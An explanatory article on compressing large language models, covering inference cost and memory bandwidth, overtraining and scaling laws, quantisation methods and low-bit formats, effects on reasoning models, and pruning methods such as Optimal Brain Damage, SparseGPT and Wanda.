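# Model compression and the spread of advanced AI capabilities to cheaper hardware

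## What makes a large model expensive to run, and what counts as compressing it

Model compression makes a trained neural network cheaper to run while preserving as much of its ability as possible. Engineers compress a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits (quantisation), removing parts of it (pruning), or training a smaller model on the original's output (distillation). A compressed model may fit on a single graphics card where the original needed a rack of them, so compression affects who can use an advanced AI system and how soon. It also matters for regulation, because some laws determine which AI models they cover by the amount of computation used to train them.

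### Parameters, tokens and arithmetic

A language model is a long calculation that uses adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. A large model has billions of them. The model processes text in tokens, pieces of about three quarters of an English word, and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. To produce a passage, the software picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

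Training sets the model's parameters. The training software runs the model over existing text, checks how much probability it gave to the token that came next, and adjusts every parameter slightly to raise that probability. Prediction error is measured by the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. Lower loss is better, and a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5% for the correct token. Running the trained model is called inference.

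Two rules of thumb from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimate the computation needed for inference and training. They count it in FLOP, which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. In inference, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. Training runs this same forward pass, then adds a backward pass to work out how each parameter should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation because the software must compute gradients both for the parameters and for the inputs they multiply (*CWM*, 2025, a report on a model for writing code). Training therefore takes about 6N FLOP per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

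The rules leave out attention, which relates each token to earlier ones and takes more computation as the text gets longer. The omission matters little for training on short texts. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared 6ND with a full count of operations for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the two differed by at most about 10%.

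### Memory sets the speed

By the first rule, a model with 30 billion parameters needs 60 billion FLOP per token. A modern graphics card can do that much computation in a fraction of a millisecond, but it takes far longer to produce a token because it also has to fetch the parameters from memory. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) describes two phases of inference. The chip first processes the whole prompt in parallel, so it uses each parameter it fetches for many tokens. It then generates the answer one token at a time, reading the parameters again for each one. The speed of this second phase depends on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the chip can read per second.

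If each of the 30 billion parameters takes 16 bits, or two bytes, together they fill 60 GB. Yuan and Long's figures imply a bandwidth of roughly 1.8 terabytes a second for Nvidia's RTX 5090 consumer card. At that rate, reading all the parameters once takes 33 milliseconds, which limits the speed to 30 tokens a second. The arithmetic takes about 0.14 milliseconds of that, so the card's arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. *LIMINAL* (2025), a modelling study of inference hardware, similarly puts the use of arithmetic units at 1% or less when few people share a machine.

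Bandwidth also limits ordinary processors, which are slower. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) puts a desktop or server processor at about one trillion FLOP per second but only about 50 GB/s of bandwidth. The ceilings for the same model are then as follows.

| Bits per parameter | Size of the weights | Ceiling at 1.8 TB/s | Ceiling at 50 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 60 GB | 30 tokens/s | 0.8 tokens/s |
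| 8 | 30 GB | 60 tokens/s | 1.7 tokens/s |
| 4 | 15 GB | 120 tokens/s | 3.3 tokens/s |

Speed matters only if the model fits in memory, though. The RTX 5090 has 32 GB. The 16-bit version does not fit, the 8-bit version leaves 2 GB for everything else, and the 4-bit version fits with room to spare.

Real machines fall short of these limits. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia data-centre cards, with one user at a time. In the main test, the L4 card reached 81% of the speed its bandwidth allows, while the H100, which has eleven times the bandwidth, reached 27%. Part of the H100's shortfall came from the time the host computer spends launching thousands of small operations. Removing most of that overhead sped up the H100 by 26% and the L4 by only 3%.

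Using fewer bits did not reliably bring the expected speed either. On the L4, one model took 62 milliseconds per token at 16 bits. With 4-bit weights, it took 59 and 45 milliseconds using two common software packages, and 17 using a third that was better suited to the card. The table's fourfold gain depends on software that moves the smaller numbers efficiently.

A company that serves many people at once can process their requests together, so that each reading of the weights produces a token for every user. Yuan and Long estimate that an RTX 5090 running a 4-bit model would need about 117 simultaneous users before arithmetic, rather than reading the weights, became the limit. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) classes training as limited by arithmetic, and inference for a few users as limited by reading weights. Shrinking the stored weights therefore helps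 most where few people share a machine.

Weights are not the only thing in memory. To avoid repeating work on earlier text, the software stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for each token at each layer of the model. This store is the key-value cache. Its size per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number,

where the heads are parallel units of the attention calculation. Chen's test models include Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta, which has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number that comes to 128 KB per token. A text of 8,192 tokens needs about 1 GB, a small addition to 16 GB of weights. A text of 131,072 tokens, about the length of a long novel, needs 17 GB, more than the model itself.

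The chip must reread the cache, as well as the weights, for every new token, so the maximum speed is memory bandwidth divided by the combined size of the weights and cache. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of inference chips, concludes that at long context the cache limits speed more than model size does. Serving several users together doesn't help here, because each user has a separate cache. Compressing the weights doesn't shrink the cache either. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B shrinks to about 4 GB, but the cache for the long text still takes up 17 GB.

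### Mixture of experts

Many of the largest recent models use only some of their parameters to process each token. In these mixture-of-experts models, some layers contain many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing network sends each token to a few of them. The parameters a token passes through are the active parameters, and N in the 2N and 6N rules counts only these.

DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, because its router picks 8 of 256 experts. Each token takes about 74 billion FLOP, where a conventional model of the same size would need 1.3 trillion. But the next token may need different experts, so the machine has to hold all of them in memory. Yuan and Long put the memory needed at roughly 400 GB, even at 4 bits per parameter. With a single user, the design reduces the data read from memory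 for each token, since only the active weights are read, but the operator still has to pay for enough memory to hold the whole model.

With many users, tokens scatter across the experts, so fewer tokens share each reading of an expert's weights. Yuan and Long calculate that this multiplies the number of users needed to keep a chip's arithmetic units busy by 32. They argue for one vendor's accelerator, and the lead author works in industry, so their price comparisons call for some caution, but the counts of parameters and experts do not depend on those comparisons.

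### Small models with a lot of training

The cheapest way to run a 30-billion-parameter model may be to have trained a smaller one in the first place. How much quality that costs is a question for scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and its training data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the added loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the added loss from training on only D tokens. Both fitted exponents are near a third, so halving the second term takes roughly eight times as many parameters, and halving the third takes roughly eight times as many tokens.

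A developer with a fixed training budget of 6ND FLOP can use it for a larger model or for more training text. Kaplan and colleagues had favoured larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion as the budget grows. They tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It clearly outperformed Gopher, which used about as much training compute but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

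*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later corrected the constants, after reconstructing 240 of the data points from a published chart and finding that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. The original constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which does not match how Chinchilla itself was trained. The corrected ones (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478, β = 0.3658) bring the ratio back to about 20. The form of the law is also an approximation. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) found that, on small models, adding the two penalties leaves about three times the error of a formula in which the larger penalty dominates.

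Twenty tokens per parameter is the best ratio for training and takes no account of use, a point that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also stresses. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, put use into the sum. For a given quality they minimise

6N × (training tokens) + 2N × (tokens processed in use).

Both terms grow with N, so the more people will use a model, the more compute a developer can save by making it smaller and training it for longer. Training a small model on far more data than is compute-optimal, so that it is cheap to run, is called overtraining. In the paper's example, a developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects 2 trillion tokens of use saves 17% of the total compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text. The 17% figure is uncertain because it relies on the original Chinchilla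 constants, but the conclusion that heavy use favors a smaller model is sound because it follows from the second term of the sum.

Meta trained Llama-3-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter, which took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND rule. The same compute at 20 tokens per parameter would have trained a model of about 77 billion parameters. With the corrected constants, the scaling law predicts a loss of about 1.97 for the larger model and about 2.02 for the smaller one. The 8-billion-parameter model's predicted loss is only slightly higher, and it needs about a tenth of the memory and arithmetic per token.

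The true difference is probably somewhat larger. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models at up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and found that the loss kept falling, but more slowly than a law fitted at ordinary ratios predicts. Only their smallest model, with 150 million parameters, was trained at the highest ratio.

Overtraining is now normal practice. Huang and colleagues checked 257 published base models and found a median of about 6,800 training tokens per parameter for models below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 for those between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 for those between 10 and 100 billion. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues for going further when a system draws many answers to each question and keeps the best, because every extra answer adds to the cost of running the model. The supply of useful data limits how much further overtraining can go, according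 to *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026), which cites Qwen2-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model trained on 12 trillion tokens, about 1,200 times the compute-optimal amount.

### What counts as compression

Compression starts from an existing model and produces one that is cheaper to run and meant to behave like it. Quantisation and pruning plainly fit that definition. Distillation fits less neatly, since the smaller model may start from random numbers like any other, but it counts because the smaller model learns to reproduce what the larger one supplies. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) accordingly includes the compute needed to train the larger model if nobody has trained it yet.

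Training a better small model from scratch is not compression, although it can save just as much memory. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, so at 16 bits it needed 140 GB where Gopher needed 560 GB. Quantising Gopher to 4 bits would have saved the same amount. Hoffmann and colleagues instead trained a new model, which used a similar training budget more efficiently and performed better than Gopher.

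Better hardware also makes a model cheaper or faster to run, without changing the model. In Chen's timings, moving a 7-billion-parameter model from the L4 to the H100 without compressing it cut the time per token from 62 milliseconds to about 15. Keeping the model on the L4 and using 4-bit weights with the right software cut it to 17.

All three make a given capability cheaper, and they are usually combined, as when someone runs an overtrained model at 4 bits on a new graphics card. A fall in the price of some level of performance therefore does not measure the effect of compression alone.

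Who can apply these methods depends on how a developer releases a model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-R1 or Llama-3.1-8B, run them on suitable hardware, quantise or prune them, and share the result. The developer has no practical way to recall the copies. A hosted model's parameters stay on the company's machines, and customers send and receive text. The company may well compress the model to save money, and customers may never learn of it, but they cannot compress it themselves. They can still use its answers to attempt distillation, whether or not the company permits it.

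## Quantisation: storing a model's numbers with fewer bits

Quantisation replaces each of a model's weights with the nearest value on a short list and stores only that value's position on the list. A shorter list makes the model smaller but the rounding errors larger. The simplest methods need no further training.

### Rounding to a grid

Four bits can represent 16 codes. A common scheme uses 15 of them, the whole numbers from −7 to 7, so that the range is symmetrical around zero. The software takes the largest weight, ignoring its sign, and divides it by 7 to get the step, which is the distance between neighbouring values the codes can represent. It then divides every weight by the step, rounds to the nearest whole number and stores the result. When the model runs, the software multiplies each code by the step to get an approximate weight back.

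For the weights 0.12, −0.50, 0.33 and 0.91, the step is 0.91 / 7 = 0.13.

| Weight | Weight ÷ step | Stored code | Recovered weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.13 |
| −0.50 | −3.85 | −4 | −0.52 |
| 0.33 | 2.54 | 3 | 0.39 |
| 0.91 | 7.00 | 7 | 0.91 |

Rounding changes each weight by at most half a step, or 0.065. But if the last weight were 9.1, the step would be 1.3 and the other three weights would round to zero. An unusually large value like this, called an outlier, reduces the precision of every weight that shares its step.

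Quantisation software divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block its own step size, or scale, so an outlier reduces precision only within its own block. The scales also take up memory. *1-Bit Wonder* (Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 4-bit format with a 16-bit scale for every 64 weights, which uses 4 + 16/64 = 4.25 bits per weight. A model with 30 billion parameters then needs 15.9 GB, compared with 15 GB without the scales.

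Basing the scale on something other than the largest weight can reduce the total error. Suppose there are only three codes, −1, 0 and 1. A step equal to the largest weight, 0.91, turns the four weights above into 0, −0.91, 0 and 0.91. A step equal to their average size, 0.465, turns them into 0, −0.465, 0.465 and 0.465. The largest weight loses about half its value, but the total squared error falls from 0.29 to 0.23. *Scale Sensitivity in Low-Bit Post-Training Quantization* (Von Berg, Datres and colleagues, 2026) tested different rules for choosing the scale on five language models. The choice made a substantial difference at 2 to 3 bits and almost none from 6 bits upwards.

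### Making the errors matter less

A rounding error matters only if it changes a layer's output, which is a sum of weights multiplied by inputs. These inputs, called activations, are the numbers that the previous layer computed from the text. According to *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025), early methods were designed to keep the weights close to their original values, while more recent ones are designed to keep the output close to its original value. The more recent methods need a sample of text, called calibration data, to estimate typical activations.

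GPTQ, one of the most common methods, rounds a layer's weights in sequence and, after each rounding, adjusts the remaining weights to offset the error so far. Suppose two inputs always have the same value, and their weights are 0.33 and 0.20. Rounded separately to the nearest multiple of 0.13, the weights become 0.39 and 0.26, and their sum is 0.12 too large. GPTQ instead rounds 0.33 to 0.39, then subtracts the excess 0.06 from the second weight, which becomes 0.14 and rounds to 0.13. The sum is then 0.52, only 0.01 below the true 0.53. Real inputs never match perfectly, so GPTQ uses the calibration data to estimate how much one weight can compensate for another.

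AWQ uses the calibration data to find the channels, or input positions, where errors in the weights do the most damage, and rescales them to reduce those errors (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026, *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*). For instance, the software can double a weight of 0.33 and halve the input it multiplies, which leaves their product unchanged. The doubled weight, 0.66, rounds to 0.65, which is equivalent to 0.325 on the original scale, so the error falls from 0.06 to 0.005. In general, doubling a weight halves its largest possible error, as long as the weight doesn't become so large that it stretches the grid for its whole block.

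SmoothQuant deals with outliers in the activations. When a channel has very large activations, the method divides them by a constant and multiplies the matching weights by the same constant. An activation of 60 and a weight of 0.1 might become 12 and 0.5. This makes the activations much easier to round and the weights somewhat harder.

Other methods, such as QuaRot, rotate the numbers, which means replacing each number in a group with a weighted mixture of all of them. Rotating the weights and the inputs together leaves the layer's output unchanged. For example, one rotation turns 0.12, −0.50, 0.33 and 9.1 into about 4.5, −4.1, −4.9 and 4.7. This spreads the outlier over all four numbers and reduces the step from 1.3 to 0.70. Real models use much larger groups, which spread an outlier more thinly.

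No method is best in every case. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that AWQ and GPTQ did about equally well at 4 bits. Of two methods for compressing the key-value cache, QuaRot was generally better on the larger models, but it cut the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model with extreme outliers from 63% to 6%. The other method lowered that model's score by less than 2 points.

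### Which numbers to round, and when

Most people who quantise a finished model round only its weights. The chip then has less to read from memory, but the software still expands the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying. Rounding the activations as well lets a suitable chip multiply in low precision. Rounding the key-value cache saves memory on long texts. The shorthand W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, and W8A8 means 8 bits for both.

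Activations are harder to round than weights. When Kumar and colleagues applied rounding during training, runs with 3-bit weights were stable, but runs with 3-bit activations or a 3-bit cache often became unstable. The coarser scale used for activations explained part of the difference, but activations were still more sensitive to rounding when the scales were equally fine.

Developers can round a model's numbers after or during training. Post-training quantisation rounds a finished model. If that degrades the model too much, the developer can use quantisation-aware training, in which the model learns with the rounding in place. The training software keeps a precise copy of each weight, say 0.33, but uses the rounded value, 0.39, to compute the model's predictions. It then applies the correction to the precise copy. Small corrections add up until the copy rounds to a different value, so the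 model learns weights that work well after rounding. This costs slightly more than ordinary training and saves money only when the model runs. Low-precision training also rounds the activations, and usually the numbers in the backward pass, which makes training cheaper.

Rounding weights during training can keep them from settling, as *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with a single weight. Suppose the weight works best at 0.25 but must be rounded to a whole number. Training pushes it up when it rounds to 0 and pushes it down three times as hard when it rounds to 1. The weight therefore keeps switching, however long training continues, and spends about a quarter of its time at 1, where the loss is nine times as high as at 0.

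### 4-bit formats and models trained for them

Whole-number codes are evenly spaced, while floating-point codes are closer together near zero, where most weights lie, and further apart for large values. Before scaling, a 4-bit floating-point number can have a size of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. In the MXFP4 format, 32 neighbouring numbers share an 8-bit scale, which brings the total to 4.25 bits per number. In Nvidia's NVFP4 format, 16 numbers share a scale, and the total is 4.5 bits per number.

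Simply converting a finished model to such a format can lower its scores considerably. When Liu and colleagues converted the weights, activations and cache of a 32-billion-parameter model to MXFP4, its average score fell by 12 points. With FlatQuant, which transforms the numbers before rounding them to 4-bit whole numbers, the score fell by only 2 points.

Training in the format works much better. Kim and colleagues trained a 430-million-parameter model on 12.8 billion tokens with different combinations of 4-bit techniques. The loss was 3.245 in 16-bit training and 3.280 with the best NVFP4 recipe that covered both the forward and backward passes. This increase of about 1% lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 3%. Most of the increase came from the forward pass.

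Some developers now release open-weight models in 4-bit form. OpenAI published most of the weights of its gpt-oss models in MXFP4. Maskey and colleagues cite Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as a sign of a trend towards 4-bit whole numbers with block scales.

Whether a model trained for 4 bits has been compressed depends on when the developer added the rounding. If the developer trained it at 16 bits and added rounding near the end, the 4-bit version is a cheaper substitute for a 16-bit original. If the rounding was in place almost from the start, there was never a 16-bit model worth running, and the developer simply designed a model that is cheap to run. Either way, a user who downloads a 4-bit release already has most of the saving in memory. Going down to 2 bits would only halve the size of the weights again, and it usually damages the model's performance severely.

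### Effective parameters and one-bit models

Fewer bits per weight leave room for more weights in the same memory. To work out whether that is a good trade, Kumar and colleagues trained 465 models, most of them with 30 to 220 million parameters, at different precisions, and checked the results on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. They found that a model with N parameters trained with P-bit weights has about the same loss as a full-precision model with

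N(1 − e^(−P/g))

parameters, where g is a constant fitted to the results. They call this the effective parameter count. It rises quickly over the first few bits and then levels off. If the weights, activations and cache all have the same precision, the bracket is cubed, because each kind of rounding reduces the count separately.

Maskey and colleagues fitted the same formula to larger models, of up to 3.9 billion parameters. They used a grid whose values cluster where the weights do, rather than an evenly spaced one, and found g to be about 3.3. They then trained three models on 150 billion tokens each, with each model sized so that its weights take up roughly 7.8 GB. The effective counts below follow from their formula. The scores are percentages on tests of general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (MBPP).

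| Parameters | Bits per weight, with scales | Effective parameters | MMLU | GSM8K | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 16 | 4.0 billion | 33.2 | 27.9 | 19.0 |
| 12 billion | 4.25 | 8.7 billion | 50.9 | 48.5 | 26.4 |
| 31 billion | 1.25 | 9.7 billion | 51.6 | 45.3 | 30.0 |

The 4-bit model beat the 16-bit one on all 12 benchmarks in the study. The 1-bit model beat the 4-bit one on nine, often narrowly. Maskey and colleagues conclude that, for a given amount of memory, the best choice is the lowest precision at which training is stable. Their scaling law is weak support for this, because effective parameters per bit rise as P falls for any value of g, so the formula would have favoured fewer bits whatever the data. The three trained models are better evidence, strong for 4 bits over 16 but only modest for 1 bit over 4.

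The larger models have other disadvantages. By the 6ND rule, the 31-billion-parameter model took nearly eight times as much computation to train as the 4-billion-parameter one. On the same graphics card, the 31-billion-parameter model generated 61 tokens per second, compared with 79 for the 4-bit model and 89 for the 16-bit one.

Ternary models, a related design, have weights of −1, 0 or 1. People often call them 1.58-bit models because a choice among three values carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information. They do worse than 16-bit models with the same number of parameters. *pQuant* (2026) compared training losses up to 1.3 billion parameters and found a persistent gap for both one-bit and ternary versions of BitNet, a well-known design of this kind. Keeping a small set of 8-bit weights in each layer nearly closed the gap. The gap at equal parameter counts is compatible with the results of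 Maskey and colleagues, whose 1-bit model had almost eight times as many parameters as the 16-bit model it was compared with.

An existing model can also be made ternary. *Attend to Your Own Thoughts* (2026) did this for reasoning models of 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, using about 4 million tokens of calibration text. The smallest reached about 90% of the average score of a 2-billion-parameter BitNet model on four mathematics and coding tests. Its conversion used a millionth of the tokens that the BitNet model was trained on, not counting the text used to train the original 16-bit model.

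For models quantised after ordinary training, 4 bits remains the safer choice. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) found that 4-bit models generally gave a good combination of accuracy and reliability for a fixed total number of bits.

The best precision for training has to be worked out separately, because the limit there is computation rather than memory. Kumar and colleagues put it at 7 to 8 bits, however much computation is available. Kim and colleagues predict that it rises with computation, because their scaling law includes a penalty for rounding that never shrinks and so matters more as the rest of the loss falls. Their law predicted the results of their larger runs better than earlier laws did, but the largest of those models had 0.9 billion parameters.

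The effective-parameter formula may also depend on the number format. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proved for a simple linear model that whole-number rounding, whose error is about the same for large and small values, reduces the effective model size. Floating-point rounding, whose error grows with the value, adds other errors but does not reduce the effective size. However, Kumar and colleagues found that their formula also fitted floating-point weights well in real language models.

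### Do overtrained models suffer more?

Kumar and colleagues also measured what happens when someone rounds the weights of a finished 16-bit model. The added loss followed

C × (D^0.51 / N^0.34) × e^(−P/0.59),

where D is the number of training tokens, P is the number of bits after rounding and C is a constant. By this formula, each bit removed multiplies the damage by about 5.4. Doubling the training text increases the damage by about 42%, and doubling the number of parameters reduces it by about 21%.

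This would be a problem for cheap hardware, because the small models people most want to run on it are usually overtrained. If the formula held for a model as heavily trained as Llama-3-8B, rounding would do about ten times as much damage to it as to the same model trained on 20 tokens per parameter. With enough training text, the added damage would outweigh the benefit of the extra training, and further training would make the quantised model worse. At 8 bits, reaching that point would take far more text than is practical. Kumar and colleagues expect the effect to become noticeable at around 5 bits for models trained on well over 1,000 tokens per parameter. They suggest that a heavily trained model stores more information in each weight, so any change to the weights does more harm.

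Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found a different cause, the lowering of the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. They quantised hundreds of saved checkpoints from six open training projects, with models of up to 32 billion parameters and up to 15 trillion training tokens. One of the models, SmolLM3, has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 11 trillion tokens, or about 3,700 per parameter. The damage from 4-bit rounding rose early in its training, stayed roughly level for trillions of tokens, and jumped only near the end, when the developers lowered the learning rate.

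Developers normally lower the learning rate by the end of training, so it is easy to confuse the effect of the lower rate with the effect of training on more text. To separate the two, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate and lowered the rate after different amounts of text, from about 10 to 100 billion tokens. Quantisation damaged the finished models by similar amounts. The team also repeated part of the analysis by Kumar and colleagues. With the original schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually throughout training, damage grew with the amount of text. With a constant rate followed by a short decline, damage grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and hardly at all in a 160-million-parameter one. Kumar and colleagues had also seen damage grow under a second schedule, but they tried it only on their smallest model,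 and it too lowered the rate throughout training.

The amount of training text may still matter somewhat. Kim and colleagues list a 2025 scaling law for quantisation-aware training in which the damage also grows with the number of training tokens. Their own law for low-precision training has no such term, and it predicted losses well on published experiments with up to 800 tokens per parameter, though those models had at most 200 million parameters. Together, these results make it doubtful that long training alone makes a model hard to quantise. A developer can reduce the problem by keeping the learning rate higher, or by averaging the weights of several versions of the model, which made models more robust to quantisation in tests by Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues.

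The evidence that quantisation harms small models more is much stronger. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rounding errors through the layers of several models and found that larger models amplify them less. It also found that 4-bit weights usually preserve performance and that 2-bit weights often cause broad damage. At 3 bits, the result depends on the task, the method and model size.

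### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a long intermediate text, the reasoning trace, before its final answer. Rounding errors might build up over thousands of tokens, so a quantisation method that works well for short answers might not work well for reasoning traces. Liu and colleagues tested quantised reasoning models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on mathematics, science and programming. The table gives the change in average score, in percentage points, for four smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each figure is for the method that worked best.

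| Parameters | Score at 16 bits | 4-bit weights | 3-bit weights | 8-bit weights, activations and cache | 4-bit weights, activations and cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 48.7 | −1.4 | −10.7 | +1.0 | −10.3 |
| 7 billion | 63.3 | +0.6 | −4.5 | +0.9 | −10.4 |
| 14 billion | 71.9 | −1.6 | −2.8 | +1.0 | −4.5 |
| 32 billion | 74.5 | −0.8 | −3.2 | +0.6 | −2.3 |

Liu and colleagues call quantisation lossless if it lowers a model's score by up to 1 point, and risky if it lowers it by 3 points or more. By that standard, using 8 bits throughout is safe. They describe 4-bit weights as nearly lossless, although two of the four models lost slightly more than 1 point. The small gains at 8 bits are probably due to chance, since there is no obvious reason for rounding to improve a model. This suggests that differences of about a point mean little.

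Losses were larger on harder problems and varied with how the developer had trained the model. With 3-bit weights, QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, lost about 15 points on a set of competition mathematics problems, while the distilled model of the same size lost about 10. This comparison includes only one model of each kind, so it is weak evidence for a general rule. Even with these losses, quantising a large model can be better than choosing a small one. At 3 bits, the two 32-billion-parameter models take up about as much memory as the 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, and they scored about 17 points higher on programming.

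Quantised models may lose some accuracy because they fail to stop reasoning once they have reached the right answer. Lotfi and colleagues examined the wrong answers that a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model gave to 500 mathematics problems. They classified the errors with another language model, which they had first checked against human judgements. They report that in up to 52% of failures, the model had reached the right answer in its reasoning trace and then abandoned it. The highest share came from AWQ with 3-bit weights.

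| Version of the model | Wrong answers | Right answer found, then abandoned | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 72 | 19 | 26% |
| 3-bit weights, GPTQ | 142 | 39 | 27% |
| 4-bit weights, activations and cache, FlatQuant | 168 | 64 | 38% |
| 3-bit weights, AWQ | 265 | 139 | 52% |

With GPTQ, abandoned answers and other errors both doubled, so abandoned answers made up about the same share of all errors. Even with AWQ, other errors rose from 53 to 126. If the AWQ model had kept every right answer it found, it would still have scored only about 75%, while the 16-bit version actually scored 86%. Quantisation had made the model worse at solving the problems as well as at settling on an answer.

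To find where the model went wrong, Lotfi and colleagues compared the probabilities that the 16-bit and 3-bit versions assigned to each next token. They agreed closely on mathematical symbols. They differed most where the 16-bit model's predictions were already uncertain, and there the 3-bit model was more likely to write words such as "wait" or "alternatively" and start a new line of reasoning. The average reasoning trace grew from 5,200 tokens to 23,400. This nearly cancels the gain in speed, because 3-bit weights make generating each token at most about five times faster, and the model now writes 4.5 times as many tokens. The milder settings, 8 bits throughout or 4-bit weights alone, kept traces close to their original length.

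Lotfi and colleagues recovered part of the loss without retraining the model, by lowering the scores of 50 words that signal hesitation each time it chose a token. Across five models this shortened the traces by 12 to 23% on average and mostly preserved or improved accuracy. In the 3-bit AWQ model, it reduced the number of abandoned right answers by up to 58%.

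## Pruning: removing parts of a trained model

Unlike quantisation, pruning deletes some of the weights, which requires a way to tell which ones the model can do without.

### Choosing which weights to delete

An obvious rule is to delete the weights closest to zero. Around 1990, Le Cun, Denker and Solla proposed a better one in *Optimal Brain Damage*. They estimated how much a network's error would rise if they set a given weight to zero. When training has finished, the error is near the bottom of a valley, and moving a weight in either direction raises it. Setting the weight to zero raises the error by about

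½ × curvature × weight²,

where the curvature measures how steeply the valley rises on either side of that weight's trained value. A weight of 0.8 with a curvature of 0.01 scores 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.64 = 0.0032. A weight of 0.2 with a curvature of 1 scores 0.5 × 1 × 0.04 = 0.02. Deleting the smaller weight would do about six times as much damage.

Le Cun and colleagues tested the score on a network of about 2,600 parameters that read handwritten digits. Deleting the weights with the lowest scores raised the error much less than deleting the smallest weights. The formula predicted the damage well for about the first 800 deletions, then underestimated it. With retraining, they could delete about 1,500 weights, or 60%, with almost no loss of performance.

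The formula fails partly because it treats weights as independent. Suppose two weights, 0.3 and −0.3, always receive the same input, so that they cancel out. Deleting either one does damage, but deleting both does none. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* criticised this assumption and introduced Optimal Brain Surgeon, a method that calculates how the remaining weights should change to make up for a deletion.

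### Scattered zeros and whole blocks

Unstructured pruning deletes individual weights wherever their scores are low. This leaves a table of numbers the same size as before, with zeros scattered through it. In the usual format, a zero takes up as many bits as any other number, and the chip still multiplies by it.

Software can leave out the deleted weights, but it must record the positions of the surviving ones, which takes at least one extra bit per original weight in a simple scheme. A 16-bit model with half its weights deleted therefore needs an average of 9 bits per original weight, 8 for the values and 1 for the positions. Rounding every weight to 8 bits instead saves more memory and usually does little harm. Graphics chips also handle the irregular pattern of surviving weights poorly, because their fastest circuits multiply regular blocks of numbers. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) note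 in *Small LLMs* that scattered zeros bring little speedup on ordinary hardware.

A compromise is 2:4 sparsity, in which two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Some chips have circuits that exploit this pattern. Recording the position of each remaining weight takes two bits, so a group of four 16-bit weights shrinks from 64 bits to 36. But the software must delete two weights from every group, even if all four matter.

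Structured pruning removes whole layers, attention heads, channels or experts. This leaves an ordinary, smaller model that runs without a special chip, but deleting a whole block usually removes some useful weights too.

### SparseGPT and Wanda

Retraining a large language model after pruning takes a lot of compute, so researchers looked for methods that prune it in one pass. SparseGPT works through the model layer by layer, using calibration data to choose the weights whose removal changes each layer's output least. It then adjusts the remaining weights to compensate, much as GPTQ does for rounding errors.

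Wanda takes less computation. It scores each weight by multiplying the weight's size by the typical size of its input. In the example above, suppose the weight of 0.8 has inputs of size 0.1 and the weight of 0.2 has inputs of size 1. Their Wanda scores are 0.08 and 0.2, which puts them in the same order as before. If the error is half the squared change in a layer's output, the curvature is the input size squared, so the older score is half the square of Wanda's.

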